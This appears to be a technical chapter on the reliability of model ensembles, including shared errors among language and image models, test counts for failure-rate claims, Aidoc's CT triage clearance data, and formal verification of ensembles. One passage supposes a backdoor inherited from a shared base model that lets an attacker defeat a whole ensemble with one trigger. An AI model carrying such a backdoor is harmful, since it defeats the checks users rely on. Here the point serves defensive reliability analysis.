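Shared errors also distort tests in which one model marks another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that the judging model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts their wrong answers whenever it would have made the same mistake. Knight and Leveson had described a similar shortcut in software testing, in which testers run two programs and accept any output the programs agree on. If the hospital used a fourth model to label its test scans, it could overlook the joint misses it was trying to count.

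### What a vote gains and loses

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 language models 305 four-option legal questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% right. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The average model was right on about 75% of the questions. If 15 models of that accuracy had failed independently, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared errors made the vote much less accurate. The vote also gave weak and strong models equal weight. It was still more accurate than 11 of the 15 models, which makes it a reasonable choice for someone who can't tell which model is best.

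At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the group collectively "knows" the answers, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. A right answer from one of the models is useful only if the system can identify it.

The evidence is more favourable to ensembles when models can be wrong in many different ways. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues gave five language models 500 everyday calculations, and the models got between 45% and 63% right. The correlations between the models' right and wrong answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means two models fail on exactly the same tasks.

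ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest correlation. That correlation and their accuracies imply that both failed on about 28% of the tasks, compared with 19% if they had failed independently. ChatGPT-5 must therefore have been right on about a quarter of the tasks that Gemini got wrong. In the most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on only about 12% of the tasks that DeepSeek V3.2 got wrong.

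In one task, five models had to calculate the balance of a bank deposit after 18 months. Two gave the correct amount and the other three each gave a different wrong amount, so the most common answer was right even though most of the models were wrong. On a yes-or-no question, the three wrong models would have given the same answer and outvoted the two correct ones.

It is reasonable to expect a vote among models to help, but Herambourg and colleagues did not test one. Most of them work for Omni Calculator, whose calculators supplied the reference answers, and they counted small rounding differences as errors.

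### Choosing models that write differently

A developer may be able to reduce shared errors by choosing an ensemble's members carefully. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) propose a way to do this without labelled examples of the task.

Researchers collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. For each pair of models, they measured how much smaller a compression program could make two responses by compressing them together. Responses with a similar structure share patterns, so they compress well together. To remove the effects of length and character frequency, the researchers shuffled the contents of each response and repeated the measurement. They used what remained to estimate how differently the two models produce text.

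They compared this estimate with how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten families of benchmarks. Models that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers. After accounting for the models' accuracy and for similarity of meaning, the average partial correlation was −0.216. The relationship was weak but negative in all ten families.

Tieman and Markou then scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models and compared the 200 most diverse with equally accurate groups.

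| Majority vote of five models, per 100 questions | Most diverse groups | Equally accurate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong answers | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

Choosing diverse models removed about one wrong answer in ten. Questions that all five models got wrong fell by only 0.39 per 100, and most of the shared failures remained. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups gave no fewer wrong answers for the same number of questions answered. The method is a sensible way to choose between equally accurate candidates, but the improvement is far too small to justify treating the chosen models as independent.

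### Road signs, simulated streets and damaged photographs

In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) combined AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, three networks with different architectures. They trained all three on the same German road signs and tested them on about 6,300 images. They counted an error as dangerous if it might cause a serious accident, as when a network reads a speed limit of 30 as 80.

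| System | Accuracy | Dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 |
| Plain average of scores | 98.32% | 14 |
| Average weighted by safety | 98.40% | 11 |

The majority vote was slightly less accurate than the best network and made just as many dangerous errors. This may be partly because the researchers used the answer from AlexNet, the least reliable network, whenever all three disagreed. The weighted average did better. It gave each network a weight based on the risk from its errors on separate images, so EfficientNetB0 had more influence than the other two combined. The fall from 17 dangerous errors to 11 is encouraging, but with such small numbers some of it may be chance.

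*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compares two ways of making detections differ, using 2,000 images per camera from a driving simulator. In one system, five detectors with different architectures processed the same image. In the other, a single detector processed images from five cameras spread across 1.2 metres at the front of the car.

The researchers measured coverage, the share of objects and false detections on which at least one member of the system was right. Coverage was 80.6% for one detector with one camera. Using five architectures raised it to 95.6%, and using five cameras raised it to 90.3%. Two detectors from the YOLO family covered about 85%, while the best mixed pair, FCOS and SSD, covered 93%. Part of that difference may come from the accuracy of the individual detectors rather than their variety.

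Coverage is an upper limit that assumes some rule always finds the right answer. Real rules did much worse. Nagao and Machida scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed objects and false detections. The best single detector scored 0.588, and the best vote, which used four of the five architectures, scored 0.609. Adding SSD, the weakest detector, increased coverage again but lowered the vote's score to 0.559. FCOS and SSD had the highest coverage of any pair, but accepting every detection from either scored 0.551, below the 0.570 that FCOS scored alone.

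With five cameras, the vote's score fell from 0.522 to 0.374. The researchers judged every camera by the objects visible from the central one, but the side cameras see those objects from another angle or not at all, so the result is a poor guide to systems that convert all camera views to common positions before voting.

In *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) trained 14 image classifiers and tested all 364 possible groups of three. On ordinary photographs, majority voting made most groups less accurate than their best member, and averaging the members' scores worked better. On photographs damaged with effects such as water drops and lines, the average accuracy of a group's members predicted how much the group gained better than either of two measures of their diversity.

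Changing the architecture could make a much larger difference. On photographs with lines drawn across them, the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard network, fell from 75.9% to 35.0%. The accuracy of Swin tiny, a newer network of similar size, fell from 81.3% to 55.3%. A developer worried about such damage would probably gain more by replacing ResNet50 than by adding two more copies of it.

### Which differences matter

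The experiments used different tasks and measures, so their results give some idea of which differences between models help but do not strictly rank them.

| What differed | Measured effect | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Three-program votes failed about 17 times less often than single programs | One small task, with student programmers |
| Architecture | Five detectors covered 95.6%, compared with 80.6% for one | Votes gained far less than coverage |
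| Sensor position | Five cameras covered 90.3%, compared with 80.6% for one | Votes got worse, partly because of the scoring |
| Company | Language models from different companies agreed 2 to 7 points less often when both were wrong | Companies differ in data, method and architecture at once |
| Training method | Two ResNet50 networks scored 35.0% and 21.8% on photographs with lines | Shows different error rates, not how far the errors overlap |
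| Subnetworks of one larger network | Groups of three gained less than 0.04% in accuracy | One family of networks |

For someone building an ensemble of image models, varying the architecture is the best-supported choice. Rosales and colleagues also tried training three ResNet50 networks to disagree with each other. On misclassified photographs with lines, these networks scored 0.69 on an index of how varied their predictions were, while three different architectures scored 0.77. Rewarding disagreement did not make the ensemble more resistant to damage. A different training objective, which balanced the ensemble's accuracy against that of its members, helped with three of the four kinds of damage.

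Of these experiments, the one in the training-method row comes closest to isolating the effect of pretraining. It compared a ResNet50 that learned from labelled photographs with one that learned its features without labels. None of the experiments measured how much joint failure falls when a developer changes only the random starting weights or only the training data. Three networks trained from different random starts on the same scans may well make different mistakes on borderline cases, but they would all learn the same labelling errors.

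### What a shared base model does to an ensemble

A shared base model can limit how safe an ensemble becomes. Suppose the hospital's three models come from one base, and a blind spot in that base makes all three miss the same 2% of dangerous scans. Each model still misses 5% overall, and the remaining misses are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous scans missed, no shared blind spot | Dangerous scans missed, shared blind spot |
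|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.725% | 2.27% |
| Alarm if any model alarms | 0.0125% | 2.003% |

Because of the shared blind spot, both rules will miss at least 2% of dangerous scans, no matter how many models from the same base the hospital adds. A backdoor that survives in all three adapted models would be worse, because an attacker could defeat the whole ensemble with one trigger.

Measurements on real models are consistent with this. The ensembles that gained less than 0.04% in Rosales and colleagues' experiments were built from subnetworks that shared weights. Kim and colleagues found that a Llama model for text and a related model that also handles images gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both missed.

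Fine-tuning can reduce the overlap if it changes the features inherited from the base model, but not if the hospital trains only a new last layer.

The hospital should therefore ask each seller which base its model came from, and prefer models with different bases and architectures if they are similarly accurate. It should also compare the models' errors on the same scans, because a seller may not know or disclose everything its model was built from. If two supposedly unrelated models miss nearly all the same scans, the second adds cost and false alarms but very little protection.

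## How much testing a combined system needs

The hospital has to test its three models together on scans with known answers. The number of scans it needs depends mainly on how low a miss rate it wants to claim.

### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that it handles n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers choose n large enough that a system at that limit would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect result:

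(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For a limit of 1%, this gives 298.1, so the system has to pass 299 tests. Only dangerous scans can reveal misses. In the earlier example, 5% of the hospital's scans were dangerous, so to get 299 dangerous scans, the hospital would have to collect about 20 times as many scans in total.

| Claimed failure rate | Tests needed, with no failures | Scans to collect if 5% are dangerous |
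|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | about 6,000 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 60,000 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | about 600,000 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below p takes about n = 3/p tests with no failures, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same formula to language models tested on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model answers none of them harmfully, that is enough to claim a harmful-response rate below 1%, which takes about 300 prompts, but far too few to claim a rate below 0.1%, which takes about 3,000.

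The 95% means that the test would wrongly pass a system at the limit one time in 20, not that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being good.

To support the 1% claim, the hospital needs 473 dangerous scans if it allows one miss and 628 if it allows two. It has to decide how many misses to allow before testing, because adding scans until the result looks good gives the system extra chances to pass by luck. Allowing a few misses is often worthwhile because a perfect result is hard to achieve. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the claimed limit, would get through 299 scans without a miss only 22% of the time.

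The formula does not determine which limit the hospital should choose. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) compares this choice to aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour, which experts set through decades of deliberation rather than by calculation.

### How the count can mislead

The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent and represent actual use, and that the system does not change. Each assumption can easily fail for a reused model.

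A failure rate depends on how often each kind of input occurs. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong. Suppose a model misses 20% of blurred dangerous scans and 0.5% of the others. It misses 0.7% of the seller's dangerous scans if 1% of them are blurred, but 2.45% of the hospital's if 10% of them are blurred. Test cases are also unrepresentative if the base model saw them in training.

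Test cases that resemble each other too closely are not independent. Suppose the 299 scans come from 100 patients, and the model always gets either all or none of a patient's scans right. The hospital then effectively has 100 tests, which can only support a claim that the error rate is below about 3%. The same problem arises with successive video frames from a car, or with many rewordings of one prompt.

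Finally, the system has to stay the same. If the hospital fine-tunes a model again after 200 successful tests and then runs 99 more successfully, only the last 99 count directly towards the new model, and they support only a claim that its failure rate is below about 3%. An unannounced update by a provider has the same effect.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

The most critical systems would need an impossibly large number of tests. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that may fail with a probability of only 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy of such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of about 114 years.

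Butler and Finelli tried to predict a program's failure rate from how much it improved as engineers fixed faults. In their data from a real program, the failure rate fell by a factor of about four with each fix. Even if this trend continued perfectly, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Engineers might also combine several moderately reliable versions. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million executions and run once a second. If they fail independently, a majority vote has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli could say only that the chance is between zero and about 1%. To narrow this range, the engineers would have to measure how often the versions fail together. For the system to meet its target failure rate, the versions must fail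 together no more often than that rate, so measuring this takes as long as testing the whole system.

Even a long test can make it look as if versions fail independently when they don't. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who concluded that the versions fail independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

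Butler and Finelli's argument is weaker for systems that receive few inputs and can process test inputs quickly. By their calculation, a system with one input a day could meet the same target after about 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. The hospital's software is closer to this case, because a computer can process stored scans much faster than new patients arrive. But radiologists still have to establish the right answer for each scan, which would take a very long time for 600,000 scans.

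Other evidence can reduce the number of tests needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a billion requires about 3 billion runs without a failure. If a mathematical proof rules out failures in 99% of actual use, about 30 million runs without a failure on the remaining 1% are enough.

A test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can also be more useful than a larger test. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A developer would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts to get equally strong evidence that a model's rate of harmful answers is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. However, developers seldom know how often an attack would succeed against a safe model.

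### What earlier confidence can add

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian methods combine that knowledge with the test results. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than our design goal", and gives the least favourable conclusion consistent with it.

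Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, derive the formula. Let ε be the design goal, θ the assessors' confidence that the system meets it, and p the limit they want to claim. In the worst case, the failure rate is exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise just above p. After n tests without a failure, the assessors' confidence that the rate is below p is at least

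θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the hospital's design goal is a miss rate of 0.1% and it wants to claim a rate of no more than 1%. If it is 90% confident beforehand that the system meets the design goal, it needs 83 dangerous scans without a miss to reach 95% confidence in the claim. If it is 10% confident, it needs 569. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. A conventional calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatal accident to claim that a car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. The conservative method requires 69 million miles if prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%.

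The savings come entirely from the prior confidence, so the hospital has to justify it with separate evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by established methods could provide some of it. A neural network alone is a poor basis for such confidence because, as Bensalem and colleagues observe, its failures are too easy to find. The method also has to suit the claim, because assumptions that are cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

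The method can also estimate how much testing a system needs in a new place, given evidence from another. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatal accident, and its maker wants to make the same safety claim for a second city. If the assessors are certain that the car will be at least as safe there, it needs no more test miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million. If they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, which is more than it drove in the first city.

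*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets assessors allow for some chance that test results are correlated. As tests without a failure accumulated, confidence in the system rose at first and then fell, unless the system had a real chance of being completely free of faults. One possible explanation for a very long perfect record is that the test cases were too easy or the checkers overlooked failures. If the hospital's models, which each miss 5% of dangerous scans, handled 3,000 such scans without a miss, the hospital should first check that the scans were labelled correctly.

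### Testing each use and the whole ensemble

A developer who adapts one base model to several uses needs separate evidence for each. Testing the software on kidney stones reveals almost nothing about how well it detects spleen injuries, even if both features use the same network. One set of scans can serve several uses if radiologists label every scan for every condition and the set contains enough cases of each.

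Testing more features also makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. If a product has eleven features, all just at the 1% limit, and the hospital tests each on 299 cases with independent results, there is a 43% chance that at least one passes. To keep that chance below 5%, the hospital needs 537 cases for each feature.

Testing each model in an ensemble separately and multiplying the results may not give a reliable failure rate for the whole system. Suppose each of the hospital's three models handles 299 dangerous scans without a miss, and assume this shows that each misses fewer than 1% of such scans.

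| Rule | Miss rate if failures are independent | Highest miss rate consistent with the separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.03% | 1.5% |
| Alarm if any model alarms | 0.0001% | 1% |

The 1.5% figure is the worst case for a vote, which occurs when each miss is shared by exactly two models. The separate tests therefore support a weaker claim about the vote than about any single model.

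*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, allows developers to multiply failure rates only if they have evidence of independence, such as separate code, data, suppliers and causes of failure. Given Kim and colleagues' results, separate suppliers alone are weak evidence.

Running the complete ensemble on one set of scans and counting its misses is simpler. This takes no more scans than testing a single model for the same claim. The hospital needs more scans only if it wants to claim the much lower miss rate it hoped to gain from the ensemble. Testing the 0.03% figure directly would take about 10,000 dangerous scans without a miss.

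The test should also include the people and software around the ensemble. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two sound studies may not support a conclusion that depends on both. For example, one study might find that the software flags 95% of dangerous scans, and another that radiologists open flagged scans within ten minutes. If the second study used a product with fewer false alarms, a hospital using the first study's software cannot conclude that its radiologists will respond as quickly.

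### Eighty-one configurations

Suppose the hospital's system has four components (the three models and the software that prepares scans for them), and each has three versions. The system then has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible configurations. Testing each configuration on a separate set of 299 dangerous scans would take 24,219 scans.

The best reason not to test a configuration is that it will never run. The hospital can approve one configuration and have the system check at startup that no other is in use. The remaining 80 then need no tests as long as that check works. The check needs reliable version information, which a provider may not supply for a model accessed through its interface.

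The hospital can also leave out differences that cannot affect the result, such as when two versions of the preparation software send identical images to the models and differ only in how they write log files. This requires a complete list of what each test result depends on, because a missing entry can make an outdated result look valid. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) replayed the histories of 714 public machine-learning pipelines to study when developers could reuse old results after a change, and concluded that safe reuse depended on how completely the developers had declared those dependencies.

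The hospital can test all 81 configurations without running each one separately, because the three models work in parallel and none of their answers depends on the other two. It can run each of the nine model versions with each version of the preparation software, which makes 27 runs over the same scans, and then calculate each configuration's majority vote from the stored answers. If no configuration missed any of 736 dangerous scans, the hospital could claim with 95% confidence that all 81 have miss rates below 1%. This shortcut fails if one model's output becomes another's input, because changing the first model may then change the second one's answer.

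Developers often test a sample of configurations instead. Nine well-chosen ones are enough to include every pair of versions from different components. Such a sample is good at finding faults that occur when two particular versions are used together. But it includes only a third of the combinations of three versions, and it does not establish a failure rate for the 72 untested configurations.

### Aidoc's CT triage software

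The Aidoc product that the FDA cleared in January 2026 shows how much testing one adapted model received. Its fine-tuned algorithm and the foundation model behind it are both locked, meaning they do not change in use.

According to the FDA clearance document, Aidoc used existing scans from six US sites. Three senior radiologists determined the correct answers, and Aidoc kept the test data away from its developers. The test cases came from a different period or a different site than the training cases, so some may have come from hospitals that also supplied training data. The study used 1,769 different scans, and many were used to test more than one finding.

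Aidoc set its acceptance criteria in advance. Sensitivity had to exceed 80%, as did specificity, the share of scans without the finding that the software correctly leaves unflagged. The area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the software scores a random scan with the finding higher than a random one without it, had to exceed 0.95. Every finding met all three criteria.

| Finding | AUC | Scans with / without it | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
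|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis | 0.999 | 146 / 134 | 98.6% (95.1–99.8) | 98.5% (94.7–99.8) |
| Abdominal or pelvic abscess | 0.992 | 139 / 141 | 95.0% (89.9–98.0) | 95.7% (91.0–98.4) |
| Appendicitis | 0.995 | 141 / 139 | 97.9% (93.9–99.6) | 97.8% (93.8–99.6) |
| Intestinal ischaemia or pneumatosis | 0.988 | 146 / 134 | 96.6% (92.2–98.9) | 96.3% (91.5–98.8) |
| Obstructive kidney stone | 0.986 | 150 / 130 | 94.0% (88.9–97.2) | 96.9% (92.3–99.2) |
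| Small bowel obstruction | 0.974 | 154 / 126 | 95.5% (90.9–98.2) | 96.0% (91.0–98.7) |
| Large bowel obstruction | 0.996 | 145 / 135 | 97.9% (94.1–99.6) | 99.3% (95.9–100) |
| Spleen injury | 1.000 | 140 / 140 | 99.3% (96.1–100) | 98.6% (94.9–99.8) |
| Liver injury | 0.999 | 140 / 140 | 98.6% (94.9–99.8) | 98.6% (94.9–99.8) |
| Kidney injury | 0.998 | 140 / 140 | 98.6% (94.9–99.8) | 99.3% (96.1–100) |
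| Pelvic fracture | 0.989 | 143 / 137 | 96.5% (92.0–98.9) | 96.4% (91.7–98.8) |

These results easily support a claim of at least 80% sensitivity, but they don't support a claim of a miss rate below 1% for any finding. Even for spleen injury, where the software missed one of 140 cases, the confidence interval extends to a miss rate of almost 4%.

About half the scans in each test showed the finding, a much larger share than is normal in a hospital. Including so many positive scans is an efficient way to measure sensitivity, but it makes the software's flags look more reliable than they would be in use. If 1% of a hospital's scans showed appendicitis and the software performed as it did in the study, only about 31% of its appendicitis flags would be correct.

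The document also gives no rate of false flags per scan across all eleven findings. If the errors were independent, the measured specificities would produce at least one false flag on about 24% of scans with none of the findings. Depending on how the errors overlap, the rate could be from about 4% to 27%. As with the ensemble, only a test of the complete product can determine the actual rate.

Aidoc also relied on an earlier product that flags aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. It argued that both products have the same intended use, work in similar ways and come from a locked foundation model, so the new one raises no new kinds of safety question. The new product took an average of 45 seconds to send a notification and the old one took 10.7 seconds, which Aidoc considered comparable because both warn radiologists within minutes. Aidoc did not use the old product's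 accuracy as evidence for the new findings. In March, the FDA cleared another Aidoc product of this kind for four more findings, and Aidoc had again tested each on 280 scans.

The low sensitivity threshold of 80% is easier to accept because the software works alongside standard care, so a missed patient loses only the early warning. A miss could do more harm if radiologists started to treat the absence of a flag as reassurance. If a hospital used the software to decide which scans could wait, 80% sensitivity would mean delaying one seriously ill patient in five. The software would then have to meet a much stricter requirement, and testing it would require many more cases.

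### Subgroups and operating conditions

A system can have a low average error rate and still be dangerously weak on some cases. Suppose a tenth of the hospital's dangerous scans come from an old scanner, and the system misses 5% of those and 0.5% of the rest. The overall miss rate is 0.95%, which is within a 1% limit, but the rate for the old scanner is five times that limit. A random sample of 299 dangerous scans would include only about 30 from that scanner.

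The FDA document lists how many of Aidoc's scans came from women and men, from each scanner manufacturer, and in each range of slice thickness, but it does not give accuracy for these groups. Some of the groups were small. For example, only 36 of the scans with a kidney injury were known to come from women. Even if the software caught all 36, its miss rate for women could be as high as 8%, at 95% confidence.

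Two sexes, four manufacturers and three ranges of slice thickness make 24 combinations. To claim a miss rate below 1% in each combination, Aidoc would need to test 7,176 cases of every finding without a miss. In practice, a developer has to choose the groups where it has reason to expect more errors or where errors would do the most harm.

Testing the groups separately also makes the evidence easier to reuse. If the miss rate is below 1% on every type of scanner, it is below 1% for any mix of those scanners, so a hospital with a different mix can still use the result. It would need new tests only for scanners or kinds of patient that the original groups did not cover.

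For cars, the groups are operating conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes calculating the number of test cases from a probability model of those conditions. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe a monitor that decides whether to override a car's driving software. They suggest assessing it separately for each set of conditions, such as one software version driving on city streets on a dry day at 10 to 15 metres per second. In their invented example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions in such conditions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four errors", assessors would not know how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that such incomplete records can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic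 conclusions, even when they try to be cautious.

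## Mathematical proofs about networks, ensembles and updated networks

A system may pass many tests and still fail on an input that nobody tried. A formal proof about a neural network shows that its output stays within stated bounds for every input in a stated region, including inputs that nobody has tested. The region can contain far more inputs than anyone could test, such as all versions of a scan in which no pixel differs from the original by more than one shade of grey. Programs called verifiers search for such proofs.

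### How a verifier finds a proof

The following example is based on one that Wei and Liu (2021) give in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*. A tiny network has one input, x, and two neurons, whose results it adds:

output = max(0, −2x) + max(0, x).

Each neuron multiplies x by a weight and then applies ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose x can be any number from −5 to 3, and the output must never exceed 12.

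The verifier starts by bounding each neuron separately. The first lies between 0 and 10 and the second between 0 and 3, so the output is at most 13. This bound is too loose to prove the property, because the two neurons reach their highest values at different inputs. The verifier then splits the region at x = −1. From −5 to −1, the first neuron is at most 10 and the second is zero, so the output is at most 10. From −1 to 3, the first neuron is at most 2 and the second is at most 3, so the output is at most 5. The two parts cover the whole region, so the property holds for every x in it.

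If the limit were 9 instead of 12, splitting could not produce a proof, because the output at x = −5 is 10. A complete verifier would eventually find a counterexample like this one. Incomplete verifiers are faster, but they may stop without an answer.

An image gives a network thousands of inputs, so splitting the range of each pixel is impractical. Verifiers for image networks usually split on neurons instead, treating "the neuron is on" and "the neuron is off" as separate cases. A network with 300 of these neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A good verifier can exclude most of them in large groups, but no known method is fast for every network.

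### Proofs about a whole ensemble

A developer can turn an ensemble into one large network by giving all its members the same input and adding a final layer that averages their outputs. A verifier can then treat it like any other network, but the computation needed rises steeply with the number of members. In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) used networks with only 30 ReLU neurons each. Each neuron can be on or off, so one network has about a billion possible combinations, and five together have about 10⁴⁵. In their experiments on handwritten digits, 35% of the checks on a five-network ensemble were still unfinished after 24 hours. Checks on two networks typically took a few seconds, and only about 1% ran out of time.

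It takes less computation to prove something about each member and combine the results. Suppose a verifier proves that two of the hospital's three models raise an alarm on every version of a dangerous scan within some region. The majority vote then raises an alarm throughout that region, whatever the third model does. The "any alarm" rule needs such a proof for only one model. If the hospital averages scores, it can average the proven minimums. For example, minimums of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 guarantee an average of at least 0.53, which is above a cut-off of 0.5. The hospital could also replace the third model without repeating the proofs for the other two.

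An ensemble can be robust even when none of its models can be proved robust separately. Suppose each of three models misses some versions of the scan, but no two miss the same version. The majority vote is then always right, because it can only miss if at least two models do. The verifier can prove this by showing, for each of the three pairs of models, that no single input makes both fail. Pair checks are not enough for averaging, since one very confident model can outweigh the others.

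### Choosing ensemble members by proof

Amir and colleagues used pair checks to choose which networks to put in an ensemble. They trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with 784 inputs, 30 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. All ten had the same training set and differed only because of randomness in training, such as their starting weights. The researchers split the networks into two ensembles of five, then tried to improve the first.

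1. They found 200 images of a zero that all ten networks classified correctly. Networks rarely fail near such easy images, so shared errors there reveal a tendency to fail together.
2. For each image and each pair of networks in the ensemble, they had a verifier look for one altered image that both networks would get wrong. They used six different limits on how much each pixel could change, which made 12,000 checks.
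3. They gave each network a uniqueness score, which is 100% minus the average share of images on which it had a shared error with another member.
4. They picked out low-scoring networks and looked for a spare network that would score higher alongside the remaining four.

A developer can repeat the last two steps until no replacement helps. Each replacement reduces the number of shared errors around the chosen images, so the process must eventually stop.

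With pixel changes of up to 0.02, network 2 had shared errors in 93 of its 800 checks, which gave it a score of 88.4%, the lowest in the ensemble. It was also the ensemble's most accurate network, at 96.55%, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have kept it. Its replacement, network 9, scored 97.9%.

The published counts also show how often pairs in each ensemble had a shared error near the chosen images.

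| Largest change to any pixel | First ensemble | Second ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| 0.02 | 9.9% | 2.4% |
| 0.04 | 60% | 23% |
| 0.06 | 87% | 59% |

The randomness of training alone made the second ensemble much less prone to shared errors than the first. Training a few spare networks and choosing among them may therefore be worthwhile. But with the largest changes, most pairs in both ensembles had shared errors, so the networks in even a well-chosen ensemble are far from independent under attack.

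The researchers checked the full ensembles around 200 random test images to see whether the replacement helped on other images. The improved ensembles kept the right answer under alteration more often than the original, and their ordinary accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the original's. Replacing strong members of the second ensemble with a weak one had the opposite effect. The method also worked on pictures of clothing, but the improvement around images of coats did not necessarily carry over to other garments. A hospital using the method would probably have to choose starting images from every important type of scan.

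Ordinary attack programs search for shared errors faster than the verifier, but they miss many. In 108,000 pair checks across both tasks, the verifier found shared errors in 49,978, while the best of three attack programs found them in 27,703. Even the verifier's count may be too low because, to save time, the researchers only checked whether each network's output could change to the label it had originally ranked second.

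These figures describe deliberately chosen small alterations to easy images, so they cannot be compared with the rates at which models fail together on ordinary inputs.

### Reusing the splits from an old proof

A proof applies to particular weights, so the hospital needs a new one after fine-tuning a model again, but the old proof can make the new one quicker to find. Suppose an update changes the tiny network's first weight from −2 to −2.1. A verifier starting from scratch has to bound the output over the whole region, fail to prove the property, and split the region in two. With a record of the old proof, it can go straight to the two halves, where the output is now at most 10.5 and 5.1. Both bounds are below 12, so the property still holds.

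Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built IVAN, a tool that works this way. It stores the old proof's splits as a tree, removes those that did little to tighten the bounds, and starts the new proof from the ends of the remaining branches. In the paper's small worked example, a fresh proof takes nine bounding calculations, reusing the whole tree takes five, and reusing the shortened tree takes three. The verifier still checks every case with the new weights, so an unsuitable tree can waste time but cannot lead to a false proof.

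The researchers tested IVAN on networks whose weights they had rounded to 16 or 8 bits, a common way to make a network run faster. They also tried random changes of 2%, 5% and 10% to every weight. In the table, a value of 1 means IVAN was no faster than starting the proof again.

| Network | Neurons | 16-bit rounding | 8-bit rounding | 2% random change | 10% random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
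| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 9.5 | 3.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 1.65 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.97 | 0.57 |
| Small photographs | 4,852 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.29 | 0.69 |
| Small photographs, wider network | 6,244 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.42 | 0.96 |
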